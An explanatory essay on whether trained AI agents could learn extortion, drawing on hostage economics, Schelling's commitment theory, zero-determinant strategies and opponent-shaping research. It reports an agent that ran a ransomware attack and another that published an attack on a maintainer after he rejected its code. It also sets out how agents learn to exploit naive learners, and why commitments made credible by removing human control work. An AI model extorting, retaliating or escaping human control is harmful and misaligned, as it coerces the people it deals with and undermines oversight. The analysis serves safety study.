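# Could trained AI agents learn extortion, and what hostage economics predicts

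## What counts as extortion, and what it needs to succeed

Extortion is a demand for money or another concession, backed by a threat of harm. Economists have studied it most closely in kidnapping for ransom, where people both make the demands and decide whether to pay. AI agents, programs built on large language models that plan and act with little supervision, have begun to make such demands too. In late June 2026, an agent broke into a production database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a note asking for payment in Bitcoin. The security company Sysdig captured the agent's commands. Its head of threat research, Michael Clark, describes the attack in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) as the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from start to finish.

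The agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never stored or sent it, so by Clark's account the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data, though it also belongs to a live wallet.

A person still chose the victim and set up the servers, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The Decoder's *Jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that nobody outside Sysdig had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. If the account is right, an agent that a person has pointed at a victim can carry out much of an extortion, including encrypting the data and leaving the ransom note. Whether an agent would learn to extort because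 extortion was rewarded is a separate and harder question.

### Threats, warnings, promises and bargains

Extortion means demanding something in exchange for not causing harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. The threatener makes the demand of a target, and whatever the target gives up to meet it is a concession. Kidnapping and ransomware fit this definition with a small adjustment, since the threatener has already done part of the harm and threatens to prolong or worsen it.

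Many ordinary statements have the same "if you do this, I will do that" form. A shopkeeper tells a rival, "If you cut your prices, I will cut mine." If the shopkeeper would match the cut anyway, this is a warning. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) treated such a statement as only a report of the speaker's incentives. It becomes a threat in the stricter sense when the speaker would be worse off carrying it out.

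A promise commits its maker to providing a benefit, as when a builder agrees to start on Monday if the client pays a deposit. *Credible Commitments*, a text on bargaining between states, explains that a threat burdens its maker when it fails and has to be carried out, while a promise does so when it succeeds and has to be kept. Extortion needs both, because the target pays only for an assurance that the harm will then stop. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear to silence, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding. The agent in the Sysdig case had, in effect, thrown away its ability to keep its side of the deal, although the victim could not have known this from the note.

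Hard bargaining can feel like a threat to the other party. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so they really will refuse to pay it, and the seller must take the offer or leave it. That may be ruthless, but if the buyer walks away, the seller still has the house and is no worse off than before they met.

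Deterrence is the practice most similar to extortion. A state that vows to strike back if its neighbour invades is, like an extortioner, making a threat it may not want to carry out. For that reason, Daniel Ellsberg analysed blackmail and deterrence as one game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). Deterrence differs in its demand, because the neighbour can comply by not invading and so loses nothing it already had. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between agents, offers a practical explanation for why people condemn extortion but tolerate proportionate retaliation: most parties lose from living in a world where extortion works, while the prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation.

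The order of events also matters. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), a volunteer software maintainer recounts that an AI agent published an attack on his character in February 2026 after he rejected its code. He took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. But by his account the attack followed the refusal, which makes the episode closer to retaliation than to a demand backed by a threat.

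### The baseline

All these contrasts rest on a comparison point, which philosophers call the baseline. They need one because threats and offers have the same logical form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. A salesman will provide a holiday if the customer pays and none if he does not. A threat differs from an offer in that the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline. The passer-by's injury is worse than the walk she would otherwise have had, while the customer who gets no holiday is no worse off than before.

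Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what would happen otherwise, and "otherwise" is hard to define. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay began the modern debate, compared the outcome with the normal or expected course of events, but he found a difficult case. A slave owner who beats a slave regularly proposes to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with the slave's usual day, this is an offer, but hardly anyone would call it one. Harry Frankfurt's alternative, which the ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) sets out, is to ask what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the owner there would be no beatings, so the proposal is a threat. By the same test, a merchant who raises prices is not making a threat, because the customers are worse off than last week but no worse off than if the merchant had never dealt with them.

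This is the most useful baseline for AI agents, since an agent that refuses extortion but still does business must be able to tell a threat from a poor offer. However, it leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a supplier will hand over a life-saving drug only if the patient commits a crime. The supplier takes away nothing the patient would have had without the supplier, but Frankfurt still counts the proposal as a threat because the patient depends on the supplier and the demand is improper. An agent that controls a service other agents cannot do without, and threatens to withdraw it, will be hard to classify for the same reason.

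### Four requirements

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 from him for not pressing it.

An extortionist needs leverage, meaning the power to harm something that the victim values and cannot easily protect. Frankfurt imagined a robber confronting someone who owns magic boots that carry the wearer instantly out of reach. The owner has no reason to give in to "Your money or your life", however sincere the robber is. Similarly, a company with backups doesn't need to pay a ransomware gang to recover an encrypted database.

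The target must also be able to meet the demand. Schelling collected devices that protect people by making them powerless, such as the time lock on a bank vault, the notice on a truck that the driver does not control the alarm, and the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how she voted cannot sell her vote, and nobody gains by threatening her for the same reason. A kidnapper also cannot collect a ransom if he has no way to reach the family.

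Credibility is the probability, *p*, that Bob assigns to Alice pressing the button if he refuses. Refusing costs him $10,000 × *p* on average and paying costs him $1,000, so in a single encounter he does better to pay if *p* exceeds 10 per cent. If the threatened loss were $100,000, the threshold would be 1 per cent. A large threat can therefore work even when the target mostly disbelieves it. The only limit Schelling saw on the size of a threat was that it can be so terrible that the target stops taking it seriously.

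Finally, Alice must expect Bob to comply. Suppose she makes this demand of many people and always presses the button when they refuse. Each payment brings her $1,000 and each refusal costs her $500, so she breaks even when the share of targets who pay, the compliance rate, is one third. If every target has its own button that is certain to destroy $2,000 of Alice's money after she presses hers, each refusal costs her $2,500 and the break-even rate rises to about 71 per cent. The economist Reinhard Selten built a full model of ransom demands from quantities like these.

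Bob's calculation leaves out the effect of paying on future threats. Paying may mark him as someone who pays, and then conceding costs him $1,000 plus whatever the next threatener takes. This makes a firm refusal appealing, but the threatener has to know about it before committing to the threat. As Schelling remarked, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender is already committed.

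### Commitment

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. Bob can work that out, so he has reason to doubt her threat. Schelling thought the distinctive feature of a real threat was that the threatener has no incentive to carry it out, before the event or after. She does have an incentive to bind herself in advance, because if the threat succeeds she never has to act on it. A commitment is an arrangement that makes a party carry out a stated policy even when doing so no longer serves it. Schelling's paradox is that a party can gain power to constrain an opponent by giving up its own freedom to choose.

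In a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg described the problem as a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes. He listed four ways to make punishment believable. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down. It can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. Or it can appear irrational, and actually being irrational helps with this. Schelling illustrates the last method with a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless someone gives him $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

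Schelling added methods that suit organisations. A threatener can stake its reputation, which works only if it expects later dealings where that reputation will matter. It can divide one large threat into a series of small ones and carry out the first few to show that it will carry out the rest. Or it can hand the matter to an agent whose instructions are hard to change, and let the other side see those instructions. Schelling had lawyers, insurers and messengers in mind, but software with a fixed instruction fits the description at least as well.

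Targets can also commit themselves, and timing then decides the outcome. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If both parties can hear each other, whoever says them first wins. If they bargain by post, each may send a binding letter before receiving the other's, leaving both stuck with a result neither wanted. Better information does not obviously solve this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might never make the threat because it foresees a refusal, or the target might give in because it foresees that the threatener will verifiably commit to the harm. The essay finds no clear solution and leaves open whether better prediction helps the threatener or the target.

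In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion among the forms that conflict between agents may take. The threats might target people directly, for example by using private information extracted through AI surveillance, or target AI systems that act for people, for example by hacking a system to cut its resources. Hammond and colleagues expect such threats to become easier to make and more common if AI's ability to attack computer systems grows faster than the ability to defend them.

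The report calls the power to commit "dual-use" because it can support both trust and extortion. An agent that can bind itself to erase a secret is easier to trust than a person, who cannot forget at will. A ransomware gang that can bind itself to restore the data will get paid more often. Some commitments are believable only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives the people making them a reason to remove human control. The report's historical example is Perimeter, the Soviet system known as "Dead Hand", which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order one.

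### How an agent could learn any of this

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. If threatening raises the reward during training, the adjustments will favour threatening, even if nobody wrote threats into the policy.

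A naive learner adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats other agents as fixed parts of the environment. This causes problems when those agents are learning too. If θ is the naive learner's parameters, φ the other agent's parameters and V(θ, φ) the naive learner's expected reward, then at each step it moves θ in the direction that increases V while holding φ fixed. This calculation doesn't account for how φ will change in response to what the learner does.

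Researchers usually study such learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game that two players repeat for many rounds. In each round both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they score as follows, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, 5 points rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Suppose the other player cooperates with a fixed probability *x* and ignores earlier rounds. Cooperation then earns 3*x* on average and defection earns 1 + 4*x*, which is always more, so a naive learner drifts towards defection. Two naive learners that ignore the past end up defecting and getting 1 point each per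 round.

Cooperation can become the better choice when players remember earlier rounds. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, a defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a cooperator gets 3 every round. Cooperating does at least as well as defecting if the chance of another round is at least one half. A naive learner that counts future rewards can discover this without any notion of the partner's intentions, because it adapts to the pattern of rewards and penalties it receives. A player who controls that pattern can exploit the learner. Game theorists have found fixed rules of play, called zero-determinant strategies, that do this to take the larger share of the gains.

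In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who meets defection with defection earns 1 instead of 0 in that round, whereas Alice loses $500 by punishing. An agent can therefore learn to punish in the game without solving the credibility problem that Schelling and Ellsberg studied, which limits what the game can show about extortion.

Whether agents learn to threaten and whether they learn to give in are separate questions. Whether they learn to threaten depends on whether threats bring reward, and so on how often the targets they meet in training comply. If nobody ever pays, an agent in Alice's position loses $500 each time it carries out a threat, and training removes the habit. A naive learner in Bob's position, facing a threatener who presses the button after more than one refusal in ten, will learn to pay, because it counts the $1,000 but not the threats that its payment will attract. A developer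 could train an assistant never to threaten anyone and still release one that pays every threatener it meets. Evidence on one question is therefore weak evidence on the other. Blackmail tests on language models, for example, measure readiness to threaten and reveal little about readiness to pay.

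## How a fixed strategy can extort in a repeated game

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a simple rule of play can let one player in an iterated prisoner's dilemma force an unfair split on the other. Game theorists had long assumed that no such rule existed. A player who follows such a rule gains a chosen multiple of whatever the opponent gains, and the opponent cannot change the ratio. The player needs to remember only the last round and does not need to understand the opponent, so a very simple program could follow the rule.

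### The four probabilities

Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If Alice's strategy depends only on the previous round, it can be described by four probabilities, which are her chances of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. In tit-for-tat, where Alice copies Bob's last move, the probability is 1 after the two outcomes in which Bob cooperated and 0 after the two in which he defected.

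Let *P* be the payoff of mutual defection, here 1 point, and let a player's surplus be the amount by which their average score exceeds *P*. Alice wants to enforce

(Alice's score − *P*) = χ × (Bob's score − *P*),

where χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the two do equally well, and at χ = 3 Alice's surplus is three times Bob's. The probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 achieve a factor of 3, and the table shows where they come from.

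| Last round | Alice's surplus | Bob's surplus | Imbalance (Alice's − 3 × Bob's) | Probability that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is 1 if Alice has just cooperated or 0 if she has just defected, plus 1/26 of the imbalance. The fraction 1/26 is partly arbitrary, since any positive fraction up to 1/13 keeps all four numbers between 0 and 1.

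*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this works. Between rounds, Alice's probability of cooperating changes on average by 1/26 of the previous round's imbalance. Over a whole game, these changes add up to the difference between her final and initial probabilities of cooperating, which cannot be more than 1 in either direction. So the expected total imbalance stays within 26 points, however long they play. After 1,000 rounds, that is at most 0.026 points per round.

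This argument holds however Bob plays. Even if he remembers the last thousand rounds, changes his approach every day or tosses a coin, Alice's long-run surplus will still be three times his. The name "zero-determinant" comes from Press and Dyson's own proof, in which Alice picks her probabilities so that a determinant, a number calculated from a matrix, equals zero.

### Why an adapting opponent gives in

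If Bob always cooperates, only two outcomes can occur: both cooperate, or Alice alone defects. After a round of mutual cooperation Alice defects with probability 2/13, and after a round in which she defected she returns to cooperation with probability 7/26. In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance. If *a* is the share of rounds in which both cooperate, then

*a* × 2/13 = (1 − *a*) × 7/26,

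which gives *a* = 7/11. Alice defects in the other 4/11 of rounds. Her average score is 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Bob's is 3 × 7/11 + 0 × 4/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, so she gets her factor of 3.

If Bob always defects, the two soon reach mutual defection. Alice never cooperates after that outcome, so both stay on 1 point. The same method gives the scores when Bob cooperates at random in some fraction of rounds:

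| Bob cooperates in | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 3.20 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Bob's score rises with each row of the table, so a naive learner in his place will keep moving towards full cooperation. Alice will gain three points for every point the learner gains.

Bob could also learn a more complicated rule with four probabilities of his own. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against an opponent that adjusted all four probabilities in small steps, each of which raised the opponent's score. Every run ended with the extortioner on its maximum of 3.94 points and the opponent on 1.59. Press and Dyson had no general proof of this result, but *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose,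 2021) credits Chen and Zinger with one and extends it to players who value future points less than present ones.

Their proof requires the players' combined score to be higher when one defects and the other cooperates than when both defect. Here the totals are 5 and 2 points. If mutual defection gave each player 2.6 points instead of 1, the condition would fail, and a learner who began by always defecting would lose points by starting to cooperate. Extortion requires leverage, and Alice's is how bad mutual defection is for Bob.

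She can also demand too much. At a factor of 10, she would get 4.13 points from a fully cooperative Bob, but he would get 1.31 and have much less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows without limit, her best score approaches 4.33 and his falls to 1, at which point cooperating gains him nothing. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that discovered this kind of extortion by playing against naive learners.

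### Going to lunch

Press and Dyson advise Alice to leave her rule in place and stop attending to the game if her opponent merely adapts. But if he has a "theory of mind", meaning he realises that she has a strategy and might change it, she is playing an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

If Bob refuses by always defecting, he loses 0.91 points per round and Alice loses 2.73. He has a good reason to hold out if she is watching and can lower her extortion factor, but if she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, his refusal only hurts them both. Schelling described this advantage of commitment.

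But Alice also has to commit herself to moderation. Once Bob always cooperates, she could earn 5 points per round instead of 3.73 by always defecting. If she did, an adapting Bob would soon stop cooperating and both would drop to 1. Alice has trouble promising to keep rewarding Bob, much as a kidnapper has trouble promising to release the hostage. She gives up 1.27 points per round by keeping that promise, whereas she gives up nothing by defecting when Bob defects.

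An extortioner who is free to change strategy is therefore hard to believe. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort in games of this general kind. They succeeded only where extortion could form part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by switching alone. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

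### When extortioners meet each other

If Bob adopts the same rule as Alice, each player's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Two extortioners therefore get 1 point each. This is a serious weakness in a population where successful strategies spread by copying or reproduction, because extortioners meet each other more often as their strategy spreads.

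If everyone in a large population always cooperates, each player gets 3 points. The first extortioner gets 3.73, so others copy it. But once extortioners are common, they mostly hold each other to 1 point, while a cooperator gets 1.91 against each of them. With only these two strategies, the population would settle at four extortioners for every five cooperators, and the average score would fall from 3 to about 2.5. A newcomer who always defected would then average 3.2, and others would start to copy it.

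Adami and Hintze (2012) proved in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion with any finite factor is never evolutionarily stable, meaning that natural selection will not protect it against every rare newcomer. They also simulated 1,024 agents, some using a related controlling strategy that holds any opponent to exactly 2 points. It competed against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The controlling strategy beat Pavlov in every direct match, by about 2.45 points to 2, but Pavlov drove it to extinction because Pavlov players get 3 points from each other.

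Evolution can even favour the opposite of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players who started out as extortioners and tended to copy whoever scored better. The populations moved to "generous" strategies. Like extortion, these tie the two players' scores together, but the player who uses them bears more of the loss when cooperation fails. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten, where a player can get ahead just by making a rival do worse.

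These results are less reassuring because some extortioners are more selective than Alice. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) ran a tournament of 204 strategies. Three fixed extortioners won 85 to 87 per cent of their matches but finished 200th to 202nd on points. The highest scorers cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones. They came from an automated search for strategies with high total scores, and nobody had designed them to behave this way. Optimising for reward can therefore produce extortion selective enough to avoid mutual defection, provided there are weak opponents to exploit.

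Extortion can also last when extortioners and targets belong to separate populations, because then extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the microbes that live inside them as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Neither could extort the other when they evolved at similar speeds, but when the microbes adapted faster, the hosts evolved to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. The faster side kept making whatever change most improved its payoff at the time, as Bob does, and the slower side's slowness to change worked as a commitment. An AI agent that no longer learns would be in the hosts' position when dealing with customers or programs that do. A fixed strategy can also protect a target. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes fixed strategies against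 which an adapting extortioner does best by accepting equal shares.

### How people respond

People do not always change their play to raise their own score. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. Each point was worth 10 cents, so mutual cooperation paid 30 cents and mutual defection 10. Two of the four programs were extortioners, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and the other two were generous. All four gave students a financial reason to cooperate in every round.

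Both extortioners outscored the students they played, as the theory predicts they must. But students cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against them, compared with 67.7 per cent against the generous programs. The stronger extortioner made 19.2 cents per round, about half the 37.3 cents it would have made from a student who always cooperated. The generous programs made about 23.5 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

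This resistance cost the students money. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated in 10 per cent fewer rounds lost 1.1 cents per round, and the program lost 2.9 cents. More than half the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them. They might also have failed to work out that cooperating would earn them more, although students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated.

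Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested these explanations with 256 students. They used the stronger extortioner and the stronger generous program, varied the length of the game between 60 and 500 rounds, and told only some students that they were playing a computer. The extortioner earned more than the generous program only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. In those games, the extortioner earned 2.94 points per round and the generous program earned 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. Part of the gap in earnings arose because students took advantage of the generous program, cooperating with it in only 65 per cent of rounds overall.

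Among students who did not know they were facing a computer, the generous strategy did better than the extortionate one even over 500 rounds, so lack of time cannot explain all the resistance. People seem to give up earnings to punish unfairness when the opponent may be another person, and to mind unfairness less from a machine. If that holds outside the laboratory, an AI agent that people recognise as one could extort more from them than a person could. But only 32 students played against the extortioner in the decisive condition, so this is more a hypothesis worth testing than an established fact.

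Some experiments have tested extortion by human players. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Players who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1, while those who had the power but did not extort earned 22.1. Without such an advantage, extortion tends to pay badly. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game than generous players did, and came out ahead only when the experimenters added a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. Training AI agents to beat their opponents, rather than simply to score well, would create a similar incentive.

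### How this differs from taking hostages

Bob ends up with 1.91 points per round, which is less than the 3 he would get from fair cooperation but more than the 1 he would get if both defected. Someone who pays a ransom only gets back a person who was safe before the kidnapper arrived, and so is worse off than if they had never met the kidnapper. Bob, by contrast, may well be better off for having met Alice, depending on what he would otherwise be doing. The game doesn't include that alternative, because it has no option of not playing.

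Suppose Bob could leave and earn 2 points per round elsewhere. To keep him, Alice would have to lower her extortion factor from 3 to 8/3 or less. If he could find a fair partner and earn 3 points, she could not extort him at all. Like a monopolist, she has power over him only while he has nowhere better to go. A kidnapper instead takes away the family's better alternative by seizing the hostage.

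Alice also never tells Bob what she wants. Hilbe and colleagues, writing about the experiment in Kiel and Hamburg, call this form of extortion "implicit" and contrast it with explicit force and threats. Bob learns over many rounds that he loses points when he defects, and he may never realise that anyone is extorting him. A family that receives a single ransom note can't learn this way. They have to understand the demand, judge whether the kidnapper means it and decide before anything irreversible happens.

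When researchers report that a trained agent has learned "extortion" in this game, they mean that it takes an unequal share of the gains from cooperation and enforces that share by withholding cooperation. The agent has not learned to create a harm and sell relief from it, because the game has no such move.

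## What agents learn when they are trained against other learners

Press and Dyson derived their extortionate rule with algebra. Trained agents have since learned similar behaviour by trial and error, in experiments where their opponents were also learning. Some took more from the opponent than any zero-determinant rule could. But when two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, they sometimes ended up cooperating. Researchers at Google have argued that this offers a general way to get cooperation from selfish training, but their argument depends on conditions that a real extortion may not meet.

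### Steering a learner through its reward

With θ again for a naive learner's parameters, φ for the other agent's and V for the learner's expected reward, its update after each game is

new θ = θ + α × ∂V(θ, φ)/∂θ,

where α sets the size of the step. The slope ∂V/∂θ, which gives the direction, depends on φ. If Alice controls φ and Bob is the learner, she decides which way he moves, because she only has to make the behaviour she wants pay slightly better than the alternatives.

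A fixed extortionate rule makes limited use of this, since Alice picks φ once and waits for Bob to adapt. She can do better by changing φ between his updates. Suppose she rewards Bob's cooperation until he cooperates in every round, and then defects for one game. In that game she gets 5 points per round instead of 3.73, and Bob gets 0. His next update moves him only one step towards defection, so she can go back to rewarding cooperation before he has moved far, and defect again later.

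Bob can then average less than the 1 point per round he could secure by always defecting. Alice's fixed rule could never push him that low in the long run, because it keeps both players' surpluses on the same side of zero and the payoffs do not allow both to be negative.

### From LOLA to Shaper

Opponent shaping means acting to influence what another agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. An ordinary learner in Alice's position improves its expected reward against Bob's current parameters, θ. A LOLA agent improves its expected reward against θ + Δθ, where Δθ is the learning step it predicts a naive Bob will take next, so it accounts for how its own behaviour affects that step.

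Two LOLA agents playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, whereas naive learners had learned only to defect. The researchers had not expected this, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers.

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters and rewards, and it looks only a short way ahead. Lu and colleagues designed M-FOS to plan over a longer period without a model of how the opponent learns. It treats each game as one move in a longer game. After every game, M-FOS chooses a new policy and the opponent takes a learning step. M-FOS's reward is the sum of its scores over 100 games.

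In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that LOLA and M-FOS played, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. LOLA averaged −1.30 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.52. M-FOS averaged −0.51 against the naive learner, which averaged −2.14.

M-FOS had found much the same trick as Alice. It played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. Lu and colleagues attributed the learner's very low score to its slowness. To show this, they replaced it with an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand improvement steps before replying. Against this opponent, M-FOS averaged −0.71, and the two players' scores lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as they do under zero-determinant extortion. The trick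 no longer worked on a target that could always find its best reply, so M-FOS used extortion instead.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method. Its agent, Shaper, is a single neural network whose memory carries over from one game to the next, so it can follow the opponent's learning. It too maximises its own total reward over many games. Against fresh naive learners in the same prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 and the learners −2.8.

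Khan and colleagues also tested what Shaper did when the opponent stopped learning after two games. Shaper stopped shaping and defected against both frozen defectors and frozen cooperators, exploiting the cooperators.

Shaping does not always hurt the learner. In a larger game, Khan and colleagues had agents move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents met, each agent's chance of cooperating depended on the mix of coins it held. Two naive learners playing together scored 5.56 each, while a naive learner playing with Shaper scored 21.49 and Shaper scored 22.44. In early games, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones, which left the learner with mostly "cooperate" coins to collect. Shaper thus made it harder for the learner to defect, rather than punishing it for defecting. Shaping did hurt the learner in another grid game, where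 players can take coins at each other's expense. Shaper scored 4.63 and the learner −3.35, whereas two naive learners both finished slightly above zero.

All these agents were trained to maximise only their own reward. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article about M-FOS, reports that rewarding the agent for the average score of all players was enough to make it steer every opponent tested into full mutual cooperation. The article also notes that M-FOS's victims, unlike many of the students in Kiel and Hamburg, did not learn to punish it at their own expense.

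### Language models as shapers and targets

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) moved the experiment to language models. They trained two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, by reinforcement learning as the copies played each other. Each move was a single token, such as "C" or "D". One copy, the naive learner, saw a description of the game and the result of the last round, and it updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of each outcome. It updated only after five games, so its reward covered several of its opponent's updates.

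Two naive copies ended up defecting against each other and scored 1 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 points, close to the maximum of about 4, and its opponent averaged 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady, which kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

Starting with a less cooperative opponent made little difference. A copy that initially cooperated about a quarter of the time finished with 0.07 points, and one that initially cooperated about three quarters of the time finished with 0.01. Giving a naive copy a summary of past play did not make it a successful shaper, so the shaper probably succeeded only because it counted its reward over a longer period.

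The Gemma opponent was exploited, but not extorted in the strict sense. A target of extortion does better by complying than by refusing, as Bob does under Alice's fixed rule. The Gemma opponent would have done better by refusing, since always defecting guarantees at least 1 point. Its case is closer to fraud, in which a victim keeps paying for something that no longer arrives. Training did not correct the mistake, probably because a model that nearly always cooperates rarely defects, and so gets little evidence that defecting would score higher.

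The strongest evidence that the shaper's policy changes cause the learner to cooperate comes from *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a learning rule, DUOS, that uses an agent's own experience from each 20-round match to adjust its policy for the next. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 used for Alice and Bob. Over 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 points and a naive learner averaged 0.90. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. The researchers then replayed the matches with DUOS's policy fixed at its final state from the first run. The learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the final policy alone could not have produced the learner's cooperation in the first run.

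In all four experiments the naive learner finished below the score for mutual defection:

| Study | Trained agent | Its score | Naive learner's score | Score for mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | Gemma shaper | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Lee and colleagues | DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1 |

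The Gemma result is the weakest evidence of the four for what a shaper could do to unfamiliar opponents, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaper on the opponent it had trained with. DUOS was tested against a naive learner that learned faster than any it had faced in training. Garcia Segura and colleagues also point out that their agents could not talk. A model that can make promises or threats can influence another model in ways that choosing between two letters does not allow.

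### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two shapers can also meet. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, asked why this sometimes leads to cooperation. They first defined what a shaper maximises. Suppose a naive learner plays *M* games of *T* rounds each and updates its policy between games, using *B* copies of each game played in parallel. The shaper chooses its parameters φ to maximise

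the expected value of (1/*B*) × (its total reward over all *B* copies and all *M* × *T* rounds).

An ordinary learner maximises its reward over the *T* rounds of one game. The shaper also counts reward from later games, so it takes into account what its current behaviour teaches the opponent. The formula has no term for harming or controlling anyone.

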